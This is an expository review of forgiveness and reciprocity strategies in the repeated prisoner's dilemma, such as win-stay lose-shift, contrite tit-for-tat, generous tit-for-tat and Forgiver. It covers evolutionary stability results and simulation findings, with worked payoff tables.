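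Constant defection can even be the better reply to WSLS. In an endless game without errors, a constant defector earns b/2 per round against a WSLS player, more than the b − c from cooperating whenever b < 2c. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the same turning point, a cost of cooperation above which a WSLS population is no longer robust. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* reports that, in a borderline case with an error rate of 0.1 percent, two WSLS players average 2.995 points a round, while a constant defector gets 2.999 against a WSLS player, who gets 0.504.

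Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that this strategy (WSLS) did better than tit-for-tat in simulations of evolving populations. They explained that WSLS players correct occasional mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators by continuing to defect against them after an accidental defection. This exploitation is hardly forgiving, but it stops unconditional cooperators from multiplying and attracting defectors. Few people in experiments seem to play WSLS.

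A second round of punishment makes WSLS, also called Pavlov, a stronger deterrent. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) proposes a variant called Prudent Pavlov, whose players resume cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. They label their own defections as first or second and need no record of their partner's conduct. The condition for deterrence is the one for m = 2, which holds with Axelrod's payoffs when δ is above 0.62. A constant defector can exploit a Prudent Pavlov player only every third round, and two Prudent Pavlov players recover from both slips and perception errors.

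### Accepting the blame

Under WSLS or limited retaliation, both players suffer for one player's mistake. If Ann defects by accident, both players then defect, and Bob loses the benefits of cooperation though he did nothing wrong. Under contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, Ann accepts the punishment for her mistake.

Contrite tit-for-tat gives each player a standing, good or bad, and both start in good standing. A player is provoked if, before a move, they are in good standing and their partner is not. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts them in bad standing unless they were provoked. A contrite player cooperates unless provoked.

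Suppose again that Ann defects by mistake in round 5:

| Round | Ann | Bob | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Ann bad, Bob good |
| 6 | Cooperates, since she was at fault | Defects, since she provoked him | Both good |
| 7 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both good |

A TFT player in Ann's place would copy Bob's defection in round 7 and start the feud, whereas a contrite player knows she deserved that defection.

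This punishment deters defection more strongly than a round of mutual defection would. Ann loses b in round 6 because she cooperates and gets nothing in return, whereas she would lose only b − c if both defected. She therefore gains nothing from a deliberate defection as long as c ≤ δb, the weakest condition under which any strategy can sustain cooperation. The same condition gives her a reason to accept the punishment. If she defected in round 6 as well, she would save c but stay in bad standing, and Bob would defect against her again in round 7.

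Against a constant defector, a contrite player does as well as a TFT player, because the defector never regains good standing. Contrition's main advantage over generosity is that it lowers a player's payoff only when that player is at fault, whereas a GTFT player keeps forgiving a constant defector.

Errors also help make the rule stable. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Both a modified version of tit for tat (TFT) and always defecting meet this test.

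The weakness of contrition is that both players must agree about who did what. Suppose Bob misreads Ann's cooperation in round 5 as a defection:

- In round 6 Bob defects and believes that Ann provoked him. Ann cooperates.
- In round 7 Ann defects, because as far as she knows Bob defected without provocation. Bob, who thinks they are even, cooperates.
- In round 8 Bob defects, because he now sees an unprovoked defection by Ann. She cooperates, since she thinks that they are even.

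The alternation then continues as it does between two TFT players. Neither shows contrition because neither believes they did anything wrong. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* recommends contrition once the other players have adapted to noise, but it is about random errors in carrying out a choice, so its result does not cover this case.

Contrite players must also keep a record of standings, as Boerlijst and colleagues point out. If two players have been taking turns defecting for more rounds than they remember, they can't tell who started it. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a rule that doesn't need standings. A player normally uses TFT but, after noticing their own slip, switches to doing the opposite of the partner's last move. The player returns to TFT when both cooperate again or when the partner alone defects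 twice in a row, which limits exploitation. After Ann's slip in round 5, both players defect in round 6, Ann cooperates while Bob defects in round 7, and both cooperate in round 8.

The next table shows how many points each player loses under these rules when Ann slips once, with b = 8 and c = 2. Losses are relative to uninterrupted cooperation and ignore discounting.

| Response to Ann's slip in round 5 | Both cooperate again in | Ann loses | Bob loses |
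|---|---|---|---|
| Bob forgives at once | Round 6 | Nothing (she gains 2) | 8 |
| Both use win-stay, lose-shift | Round 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Both use contrite tit-for-tat | Round 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Both combine tit-for-tat with its opposite | Round 8 | 12 | 12 |

Immediate forgiveness loses the pair the fewest points, but it leaves Bob with the whole loss and rewards Ann for defecting. Contrition divides the loss equally but compensates Bob inefficiently, because in round 6 Ann gives up 8 points so that he can gain 2.

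### Apologies that cost something

If players can pay each other directly, Ann can compensate Bob without this waste. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied such payments in a population of 100 players who imitate those with higher scores. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, and a match lasts ten rounds on average. Before the match, a player can pay 0.25 to propose an agreement that both will cooperate in every round. If the other accepts and one of them later defects, the defector pays 4 in compensation and the agreement ends.

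Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and took what the researchers call revenge, defecting for the rest of the match once a partner had broken an agreement. They did better than players who refused to go on playing after a breach. Revenge increased cooperation overall, but a single slip could end an agreement for good, much as under Grim.

The researchers then allowed a player who had defected to apologise by paying the partner an amount a. If the player apologises, the partner forgives and the agreement continues. Otherwise, the defector pays the compensation and the agreement ends.

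Whether this works depends on a, the number of points a player gives up to apologise. Consider a cheat who accepts the agreement, then defects and apologises in every round. Against an honest partner, the cheat earns 2 − a per round, while cooperating would earn 1. If a is 0.5, the cheat earns 1.5 points a round and the partner loses half a point. If a is 1.5, the cheat earns only half a point. In general, a player earns more by cheating and apologising than by cooperating whenever a is less than c, because apologising then takes fewer points than cooperating. An honest player who slips once in a hundred moves rarely has to apologise, while the cheat does so every round.

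In the simulations, cheats of this kind took over when apologies cost less than c, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone would have sustained. When apologies cost more than c, the most successful players were those who cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave those who apologised. The gain in cooperation was large when one move in ten went wrong. Cheats who only accept agreements have a slight advantage because they never pay to propose one, so an apology must cost about 1.19 instead of 1 to beat them when there are no errors.

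Apologies can also be too expensive. They worked best when they cost at least 1 and no more than the compensation, which was 4. At an error rate of 10 percent, revenge became the better policy again once an apology cost about 7, probably because a player who never apologises still collects the other side's large apologies but pays only 4 in compensation for their own slips.

An apology that costs nothing is the same as forgiveness without an apology, since a cheat can offer it as easily as anyone else. In the simulations, free apologies helped only when the benefit of cooperation was high enough relative to its cost. The model also assumes that players always pay what they owe. Without a way to pay, they would have to accept punishment instead, as contrite players do.

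When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues let players choose both how large an apology to offer for their own mistakes and how large a one to demand for other people's, the successful players offered apologies in the same range as before. Players who demanded more than they would offer always did badly. Two such players can never reconcile, because each finds the other's apology too small.

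## Is any forgiving strategy safe from invasion?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) is not evolutionarily stable, because unconditional cooperators can drift into a TFT population. Whether another forgiving strategy can resist invasion depends mainly on whether players make mistakes. If they never do, no strategy is safe in the long run. If they sometimes do, some forgiving strategies can repel any small invasion, though under some assumptions so can the strategy of always defecting.

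### How a harmless newcomer lets in a harmful one

Constant defectors can invade a TFT population once enough unconditional cooperators have drifted in. With the payoffs and continuation probability of the Harvard experiment (b = 8, c = 2, δ = 7/8) and no errors, unconditional cooperators must make up more than 5/7 of the population (about 71 percent). This threshold is 1 − c/(δb), the same as the ceiling on forgiveness, because a defector earns the same on average whether every partner forgives 71 percent of the time or 71 percent of partners always forgive.

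*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) calls this an indirect invasion. A neutral newcomer, which earns exactly as much as the residents, spreads by chance and gives another newcomer an advantage it would not have had alone. If a few defectors keep turning up, they slow this process because they take more from unconditional cooperators than from TFT players.

Constant defectors are vulnerable in the same way. A suspicious TFT player defects in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Among constant defectors, this player always defects too, so both kinds earn the same. A player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the partner loses 3.75 points to a constant defector but earns 40 from a suspicious TFT player. This strategy can spread once about 9 percent of the population plays suspicious TFT rather than constant defection. With these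 payoffs, ending defection takes much less luck than ending cooperation.

### Two invaders at once

Indirect invasion depends on chance, but selection alone can also displace TFT. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argue that no strategy without a random element can be evolutionarily stable. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, works through their example of tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) and suspicious TFT entering a TFT population together. With the Harvard numbers, the expected points per match are as follows.

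| Player | Against TFT | Against TF2T | Against suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 48 | 48 | 21.3 |
| TF2T | 48 | 48 | 40 |
| Suspicious TFT | 26.7 | 50 | 0 |

TFT and TF2T players earn the same from each other, so their payoffs differ only in matches with suspicious players. A TFT player punishes the opening defection and the two then take turns defecting, whereas a TF2T player overlooks it and both cooperate from round 2. Compared with punishing, overlooking the defection lowers a player's payoff by c in round 2 and raises it by b in round 3, so TF2T does better whenever δ is greater than c/b, which is also the condition under which TFT can sustain cooperation. If mutation keeps a few suspicious players in the population, TF2T then spreads at the expense of TFT.

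TF2T is no safer. Suspicious players earn 50 points against a TF2T player, while TF2T players earn 48 against each other, so suspicious players spread once TF2T is common.

The argument applies to other pure strategies because each has a fixed response to moves its own players never make with each other. A twin strategy can differ only in that response and still tie with the residents. Whether the twin does better then depends on which other strategies are present. If the residents punish an opening defection, a twin that forgives it earns more against suspicious players. If the residents forgive, a twin that punishes earns more against a program like TESTER, which backed down when its opponents retaliated in Axelrod's second tournament. No fixed amount of leniency is best against both kinds of opponent. According to Brembs, Lorberbaum extended the proof in 1994 to strategies that randomise.

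### What mistakes change

These arguments depend on moves that residents never make. If every move has some chance of being made by mistake, residents eventually make all of them, and a twin that responds to them differently no longer earns the same payoff. Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history.

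Errors break the tie between contrite tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. When a partner defects by mistake, a contrite player defects once in return, and the partner accepts the punishment without retaliating. An unconditional cooperator in this population cooperates instead of punishing, and so earns c, or 2 points, less each time this happens. The loss is small if mistakes are rare, but it means selection works against unconditional cooperators, whose numbers could otherwise grow by chance.

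Ordinary TFT fares worse. In an endless game with an error rate of 1 percent, TFT players average only 3 points a round against each other because errors set off feuds, while an unconditional cooperator averages about 5.9 against them. Unconditional cooperators therefore no longer need luck to spread, and once they do, defectors can spread too.

Errors also protect always defect from invasion. Players who always defect now sometimes cooperate by accident, and a suspicious TFT player repays each accident with a cooperative move that gains nothing in return. Suspicious players therefore earn less than the constant defectors around them, so the population can no longer escape defection in the way described above. Boyd's result shows that cooperation can be stable but gives no reason to expect it rather than stable defection.

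### When stability favours cooperation

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, reached a more optimistic conclusion: in the prisoner's dilemma, two players who use a stable strategy cooperate fully except when someone slips. Bernergård (2010), in a summary of the same title, sets out what they assume:

- A machine with a finite number of states could carry out any strategy that players use.
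- The game never ends, and players care only about their average payoff per round, so losing a few rounds costs nothing.
- Mistakes are so rare that they serve only to break ties. Players compare payoffs without mistakes, then payoffs after one mistake if those are equal, then after two, and so on.
- A strategy is stable if no rare newcomer earns more. A newcomer that merely ties does not count as an invader.

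Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, illustrates the argument with a donation game in which b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose everyone cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, and defects forever if anyone breaks the pattern. Players average 1 point a round, half of what they would get from full cooperation. Without mistakes, the strategy is stable by the definition above, since anyone who breaks the pattern averages 0. Patterns with longer runs of defection are also stable, so a stable strategy can do almost as badly as always defect.

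Mistakes leave these patterns open to invasion. Suppose newcomers follow the alternating pattern until a slip breaks it, then cooperate for one round as a signal. If the partner cooperates in the same round, they cooperate from then on, and otherwise they defect forever. When they meet a resident, the wasted signal doesn't change their long-run average. When they meet each other, they average almost 2 points after a breakdown, while residents get 0, so the newcomers invade.

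The general proof considers the history after which a strategy's players do worst, which must exist if the strategy has finite complexity. A player can safely signal at that point, because no response can leave them worse off in the long run than carrying on would have. If the continuation is inefficient, newcomers who recognise the signal can do better with each other, so the strategy is not stable. A stable strategy must therefore lead back to cooperation even from its worst history, which rules out Grim. Maskin notes that win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) meets this condition with his payoffs.

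The proof depends on punishment being wasteful. Maskin describes another game in which two players each get 2 points a round, although other moves would give them a total of 5. If one deviates, they switch permanently to moves that give the deviator 1 point and the other player 4. This punishment already gives the pair the maximum total of 5, so a signal cannot increase it, and the inefficient strategy survives.

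Patience explains why always defect passes Boyd's test but fails this one. Suppose Grim players enter a population of constant defectors in the Harvard version without errors. A Grim player loses 2 points to each defector and earns 48 from another Grim player, while a defector earns 8 from a Grim player. Grim players do better than defectors once they make up more than one player in 21. At δ = 0.99, the threshold is one in 297. Always defect can resist a small enough invasion at any given δ, but the share of invaders it can resist falls to zero as players become more patient and δ approaches 1.

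### How large an invasion can a strategy survive?

Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, test strategies by how large an invasion they can repel. In their model, strategies that earn more than the population average grow and the rest shrink. A strategy's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations from which it takes over. They ask which strategies have a uniformly large basin, meaning that there is some fixed share of newcomers, playing any finite mix of strategies, that the strategy can always repel when players are patient and errors are rare relative to the players' impatience.

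No unforgiving strategy is safe from invasion. Dal Bó and Pujals call a strategy unforgiving if there is at least one history after which its players defect forever. They show that Grim, for example, is just as fragile as always defect. Suppose two Grim players are matched and one, Ann, defects by mistake in round 1, which ends their cooperation. Newcomers copy Grim except after this history, when they cooperate in the next round and then continue as if the match had just begun.

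From that point on, the residents are constant defectors and the newcomers are fresh Grim players, so the sums from the previous example apply. The rarity of the slip doesn't matter, because it reduces the newcomers' average gain from meeting each other and their average loss from meeting residents in the same proportion. When errors are very rare, the newcomers need to make up only about one player in 21 to invade at δ = 7/8, and one in 297 at δ = 0.99. They don't forgive the next defection, so players who would restart cooperation a second time could invade them in turn.

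Dal Bó and Pujals prove a stronger result for symmetric strategies, in which a player's response depends on what happened but not on who did it. To have a uniformly large basin, such a strategy must lead back to full cooperation after every history. WSLS is symmetric, and it has a uniformly large basin if 2R > T + P, or b > 2c in the donation game. If b is smaller, players can use a trigger strategy, a form of limited retaliation with n rounds of punishment. This works in every prisoner's dilemma if n is large enough.

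With the Harvard payoffs and no errors, WSLS outscores always defect as long as defectors make up less than about 62 percent of the population. This limit rises to two thirds as players become more patient. The general formula for the limit with very patient players is (b − 2c)/(b − c), so it is much lower when b is only slightly above 2c. Other invaders, or mixtures of them, may succeed with a smaller share of the population.

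Mixtures matter because a strategy can resist each invader alone and still fall to several together, which is how Boyd and Lorberbaum's pair invades TFT. Checking every possible mixture would be infeasible, but Dal Bó and Pujals prove that checking all pairs of invaders is enough, because players meet two at a time and a strategy's average payoff combines the payoffs from these pairwise meetings.

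TFT and contrite tit-for-tat are not symmetric, because they treat the player who defected differently from the one who did not. For such strategies, Dal Bó and Pujals show only that the less time two players spend with one cooperating while the other defects, the closer a strategy with a uniformly large basin must come to full cooperation. They leave open whether an inefficient asymmetric strategy could have such a basin. Their theorems cover only strategies without randomness, which excludes generous tit-for-tat, and assume that both players always see the same moves, which excludes perception errors.

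### Why the results do not contradict each other

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, prove that if the continuation probability is high enough, any equilibrium can be displaced by an indirect invasion, in which a neutral newcomer drifts in and creates an advantage for another. This applies to forgiving and unforgiving strategies alike. It need not rule out the strategies that Dal Bó and Pujals found, because they study a different game, as the table shows.

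| Result | Mistakes | Patience | Invasion considered | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | None | δ above c/b | Several rare newcomers at once | No pure strategy |
| García and van Veelen | None | δ high enough | A neutral newcomer, then another | No equilibrium |
| Boyd | Some | A given δ | Any newcomer, if rare enough | Some cooperative strategies, and always defect |
| Fudenberg and Maskin | Only as tie-breakers | Average payoffs | One kind of rare newcomer that earns more | Only cooperative strategies |
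| Dal Bó and Pujals | Rare | δ close to 1 | Any finite mix, up to a fixed share | WSLS if b > 2c, and long enough triggers |

Errors can protect WSLS from an indirect invasion by constant defectors. Without errors, unconditional cooperators are neutral newcomers in a WSLS population, and once there are enough of them, constant defectors can invade, just as they can with TFT. With errors, WSLS players exploit unconditional cooperators, as Nowak and Sigmund found. In an endless game with b = 8, c = 2 and an error rate of 1 percent, an unconditional cooperator averages about 2 points a round against WSLS players, who average 5.8 against each other. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot spread and make it possible for defectors to invade.

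This protection weakens if mistakes are very rare and matches are short. At an error rate of one in 10,000, players in eight-round matches make a mistake only about once in 600 matches, and in the rest the two strategies tie. Graser and van Veelen (2024), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, point out that selection on behaviour that occurs only after errors easily becomes very weak. In a small population, chance could then outweigh this selection, and the population would behave much as García and van Veelen describe.

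A penalty for complexity may also break the ties. *In and out of Equilibrium II*, by van Veelen and García, slightly lowers the payoffs of more complicated strategies. When everyone cooperates, TFT never uses its ability to retaliate but is still penalized for it, so a simpler strategy that always cooperates has an advantage. Always defect is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Errors, by contrast, give players a reason to keep the ability to retaliate.

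Whether a forgiving strategy is stable also depends on whether players move at the same time or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) compares the two cases for players who remember one round. With rare errors and a high enough benefit-to-cost ratio, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is evolutionarily stable if players move at the same time. If they take turns, every strategy that keeps cooperation going despite errors has to randomise after mutual defection, and none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable, although they are Nash equilibria. Cooperation rates in the evolving populations were often lower when players took turns, but by less than the loss of stability would suggest.

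## Does forgiveness evolve, and does it last?

Stability results apply to a strategy that almost everyone already uses, so they do not explain how it becomes common. Forgiving players do badly among constant defectors, who accept their cooperation and never return it. Simulations show how forgiveness can spread anyway, and why forgiving populations often return to defection.

### From defection to generosity

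In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, Nowak and Sigmund (1992) began with 100 reactive strategies in equal shares. They drew 99 at random, with p and q each between 0 and 1, and added one that was almost tit-for-tat (TFT), with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, explain that exact TFT was unsuitable because the long-run payoff of two exact TFT players depends on their first moves. In the 1992 study, pairs played an infinitely repeated game with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Strategies that earned more than the population average grew, the others shrank, and no new strategies appeared.

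The strategies closest to always defect did best at first. Against a random mixture of reactive strategies, a constant defector averages 3 points a round, the same as under mutual cooperation, while an unconditional cooperator averages 1.5. But the defectors soon drove out the forgiving players they exploited, and then mostly met each other and scored about 1 point a round.

The near-TFT players then begin to recover, because defectors can exploit them very little. Against a constant defector, a near-TFT player earns 0.99 points a round and another defector earns 1. Two near-TFT players earn 2.25 each from playing each other, so near-TFT players outscore the defectors once they make up more than about 0.8 percent of the population. Players of generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with q = 1/3 earn only 0.67 against a defector and would need to make up a third of the population to grow. Forgiving players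 can hardly displace defectors on their own, so they depend on stricter players to do it first.

Once near-TFT players are common, mistakes set off repeated retaliation between them, and a slightly more forgiving strategy scores higher. Szabó and Fáth reran the simulation with 225 strategies spaced evenly over all values of p and q. A strategy that forgave 8 percent of defections instead of 1 percent overtook near-TFT after about 750 steps. By the payoff formula, it earns 2.77 points a round against near-TFT players, who get 2.25 from each other. Strategies that forgave 15, 22, 29 and 36 percent then took over in turn.

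In the original simulation, the winner was the strategy closest to p = 1 and q = 1/3. Molander had calculated that q = 1/3 is the safe limit on forgiveness for these payoffs. Above that limit, a slightly less forgiving player earns more than the rest, so forgiveness stops rising.

### How much depends on the starting mixture

The success of generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) in Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations is not a very general result. Wolfe and Plotkin describe constant defection as the usual outcome, with tit-for-tat (TFT) only occasionally opening the way for GTFT. Nowak and Sigmund added the near-TFT strategy by hand, and a random draw of 100 strategies may contain nothing similar.

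Núñez Rodríguez and Neves reduced the population to three strategies, near-TFT, always defect and a generous strategy, to prove what happens. With Axelrod's payoffs, the generous players can drive out both of the others if q is no higher than about 1/3. If q is somewhat higher, the defectors can still die out, but near-TFT players survive alongside the generous ones. If q is very high, the defectors probably survive too. All these outcomes require a suitable starting mixture, because a population that starts with too many defectors ends in defection whatever q is.

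The number of strategies also matters. Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, arranged the strategies in a grid and varied the number of divisions along p and q. Under two common versions of the growth rule, GTFT won only if the grid had no more than 13 divisions each way. Under another version, the limit was 6. On finer grids, defectors won.

They explain this with a population that hardly ever forgives and mostly defects. There, cooperating once more loses a player 1 point immediately. The partner returns the favour with probability p, which is worth 4 points, so reciprocating a little more than the others raises a player's score only if p is above 1/4. On a coarse grid, the next strategy up from a weak reciprocator may already be above 1/4. A fine grid has many small steps below 1/4, and at each of them the less reciprocal neighbour does better.

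In another test, Júnior and colleagues used only four strategies, which approximated always defect, always cooperate, TFT and GTFT, with a good deal of randomness in each. About 82 percent of starting mixtures led to a stable population of 87 percent generous players and 13 percent near-unconditional cooperators, and the rest led to defection.

### The cycle

If mutation keeps introducing new strategies, GTFT usually dominates only temporarily, and the population cycles between strategies. This cycle can be illustrated with an endlessly repeated donation game in which b = 3, c = 1 and 1 percent of moves go wrong.

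- Constant defectors earn almost nothing from each other. TFT players lose very little to them and earn 1 point a round from each other, so they can spread once they make up about 1 percent of the population.
- Among TFT players, feuds waste half the gains from cooperation. An unconditional cooperator earns about 1.95 points a round against them, and generous players also do well. Either can take over.
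- In a population of GTFT players with q = 1/3, more forgiving players earn slightly more, by about 0.02 points a round for an unconditional cooperator. This difference is so small that chance largely decides what happens to q, which can drift a long way.
- A constant defector does better than the residents once the average partner forgives more than about two thirds of defections. This happens, for example, when half the population are unconditional cooperators and the other half still play GTFT with q = 1/3. Defectors then return and the cycle starts again.

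*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that escaping from defection is hard. In a population of 100 defectors, a single TFT player has a 1.3 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1 percent for a newcomer with no advantage. The paper concludes that cooperation can evolve from defection but is not stable.

In *Why We Help*, written for general readers, Nowak (2012) called the replacement of TFT by a generous strategy "the evolution of forgiveness" and wrote that cooperation in these simulations always eventually breaks down and always recovers. In the usual version of the cycle, forgiveness does evolve, but it keeps increasing until defectors can exploit it.

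### An alliance led by Forgiver

The cycle does not have to start if a population contains players who punish excessive forgiveness without attacking everyone else. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues found such a population in a game where the two players take turns (*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2013).

"Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma" considers all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out. One of them, Forgiver, cooperates as long as the partner does. If the partner defects, Forgiver defects once and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in between. In economists' terms, Forgiver is unconditionally forgiving but not lenient, because it punishes at once.

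When players take turns, TFT players cope even worse with mistakes than they do when moving simultaneously. If Ann defects by mistake, Bob defects in response, she copies him, and both keep defecting until someone makes another mistake. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players, who recover quickly in the simultaneous game, also fail to recover here. Two Forgiver players return to cooperation after only three moves. Ann defects by mistake, Bob punishes her, and she punishes him back. Bob has finished punishing her, so he cooperates, and she does the same.

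The table shows what a player using the row strategy earns against one using the column strategy, with b = 3, c = 1, 100 rounds and an error rate of 5 percent.

| | Always defect | Forgiver | TFT | WSLS | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10.0 | 148.4 | 24.8 | 144.9 | 280.0 |
| Forgiver | −36.1 | 174.8 | 163.5 | 166.9 | 194.3 |
| TFT | 5.1 | 178.1 | 104.5 | 176.7 | 194.5 |
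| WSLS | −35.0 | 169.1 | 162.3 | 106.5 | 230.9 |
| Always cooperate | −80.0 | 177.2 | 176.6 | 67.3 | 190.0 |

A constant defector earns 148.4 points against a Forgiver player, less than the 174.8 that Forgiver players earn from each other, so defectors cannot invade. TFT players and unconditional cooperators can invade, because they earn slightly more than 174.8 against Forgiver players. But neither can take over completely, because TFT players do badly against each other and WSLS players exploit unconditional cooperators.

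The result is a stable mixture of 82.6 percent Forgiver players, 4.1 percent TFT players, and 0.4 percent WSLS players. The other 12.9 percent use four strategies that soon settle into unconditional cooperation. WSLS is weak here and survives only because its players can exploit the unconditional cooperators. This also keeps the number of unconditional cooperators down, which does not happen in the cycle.

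Zagorsky and colleagues started the population from many random mixtures of the 26 strategies. With b = 3, 77 percent of the runs ended in the alliance, 18 percent in a population of Grim players and 5 percent in constant defection. The alliance formed in 90 percent of runs with b = 4, but in only 33 percent with b = 2, where its members were Forgiver, TFT and Grim players. The alliance is weaker at b = 2 because a constant defector receives cooperation from a Forgiver player every second move. Without errors, this earns the defector b/2 a round, which at b = 2 equals the b − c from mutual cooperation. More frequent mistakes also made the alliance much less likely to form.

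The alliance survived when mutation among the 26 strategies was added, but constant defection no longer lasted because the population moved on to Grim. Zagorsky and colleagues acknowledge that the alliance is stable partly because the list of strategies is short. With an unrestricted list, a new strategy could overcome any of these defences, as the results on indirect invasion show.

### Why large populations stay cooperative for longer

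Nowak's 2026 simulations tested whether a diverse population can also prevent the cycle when newcomers may use any strategy with one round of memory. He chose a donation game very unfavourable to cooperation, in which the cost of cooperating is 95 percent of the benefit to the recipient. A GTFT player can then safely forgive only one defection in twenty, so very little drift can make a population of reciprocators too lenient.

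In each generation, every player picks a random partner for an endless game, so each plays about two games on average. Then each player, with a small probability called the mutation rate, adopts a random new strategy. Otherwise the player compares scores with another random member of the population and is more likely to copy that member's strategy if it scored higher.

The population moves between long periods of cooperation and long periods of defection. Nowak counts a cooperative period as starting when the cooperation rate rises above 90 percent and ending when it falls below 70 percent. He finds that cooperative periods usually end because reciprocators drift into being too lenient.

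More mutation shortens periods of defection because mutants with strategies like tit-for-tat appear sooner. In a population of 1,000, defection lasted about 80,000 generations when mutations were very rare, but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.005. More mutation also always shortened periods of cooperation in a population of 100, but in a population of 1,000 these periods were longest at a mutation rate of about 0.0003, averaging about 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutations.

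Nowak's explanation is that mutation keeps a variety of strategies in a large population, and that this variety slows the drift towards always cooperating. He does not trace the process player by player, but one possibility is that some of the new strategies are exploiters. Exploiters take the most from the most lenient players, so a steady supply of them would give stricter players an advantage. At a mutation rate of 0.01, a population of 1,000 receives ten new strategies per generation. In a population of 100, which receives only one, the chance success of a single newcomer can end cooperation.

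With stronger selection, where players respond more to differences in score, a population of 1,000 cooperated more than 90 percent of the time at any mutation rate from 0.0003 to 0.04. The range is wide because defection ends quickly even at rates high enough to shorten cooperative periods. At 0.01, cooperative periods have already begun to shorten, but the population still spends nearly all its time cooperating. Above 0.05, mutants appear faster than selection can remove the less successful ones, and cooperation falls to an intermediate level.

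Earlier simulations found a weaker benefit from mutation because they used small populations. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) studied populations of 100 or 200 and found that cooperation hardly evolved when its cost was high. Nowak's results agree with this at that size. When players remembered two rounds and cooperation cost about 95 percent of the benefit, the median cooperation rate was 54 percent with 100 players, 97 percent with 1,000 and 99 percent with 10,000.

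Cooperation collapsed when Nowak raised the cost from 99.7 to 99.8 percent of the benefit, even with 10,000 players. Very strong selection also keeps the population defecting, because no new strategy can become established by chance.

The result also depends on how new strategies arise. Nowak gives each of a newcomer's probabilities of cooperating a high chance of being close to 0 or 1, which makes strategies like TFT common among newcomers. When he drew the probabilities evenly from the whole range, the process was much less effective. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012), not every strategy could arise directly from every other, and cooperation was less common than in the usual models. People usually base a new rule on their old one, so this is a serious reservation about how far the result applies to real populations.

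### Judging a strategy by its latest payoff

Most models assume that players decide which strategies to imitate by comparing average payoffs over all rounds and all partners, which few people could work out. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, studied the opposite extreme, in which players compare only what each earned in the last round of their latest game.

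Suppose a single constant defector lives among many GTFT players. The GTFT players cooperate with each other, so their last payoff is almost always b − c. The defector's last payoff is b if the partner cooperated in that round and 0 if not. If players always copy whoever scored higher, defection spreads when the defector gets b more than half the time. In a game with continuation probability δ, the partner cooperates in the last round with probability 1 − δ + δq, since the last round may also be the first. Defection therefore fails to spread if

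**q < 1 − 1/(2δ)**

This condition does not include b or c, because a player who looks only at which payoff is higher ignores how much higher it is. With the Harvard values of δ = 7/8 and b = 4c, such players can safely forgive up to 43 percent of defections, compared with 71 percent for players who compare averages. However valuable cooperation is, players with such short memories cannot keep forgiving more than half of all defections. If b is less than about twice c, though, their limit is higher than that of players who compare averages.

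In simulations with long games, players who judged by the last round did become less generous, and they also cooperated less. When b was three times c, they cooperated 37 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for players who compared averages. When b was ten times c, the rates were 51 and 98 percent. Both kinds of population went through the same cycle, but at the higher ratio, ending a period of defection took an average of 798 newcomers when players judged by the last round and 159 when they compared averages. Forgiving populations were also easier to overthrow when players judged by the last round.

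These results depend on an extreme assumption. When players took just two or three recent payoffs into account, cooperation came close to the level among players who compared averages. Similarly, players in Nowak's simulations judged strategies by about two whole games, and letting them play up to 100 times as many made no noticeable difference.

### Learning instead of imitating

People can also change their behaviour gradually in response to their own results, without copying anyone. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners who play reactive strategies against the whole population. At each step, every learner adjusts p and q slightly in the direction that most increases their own average payoff. Each learner has a fixed learning rate that determines how far they move. In the main simulations, b = 1, c = 1/2, and one move in a thousand goes wrong.

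The threshold for reactive strategies explains the direction of every change. A player increases its payoff by cooperating more if its partner's p − q is greater than c/b, which is 1/2 here, and by cooperating less otherwise.

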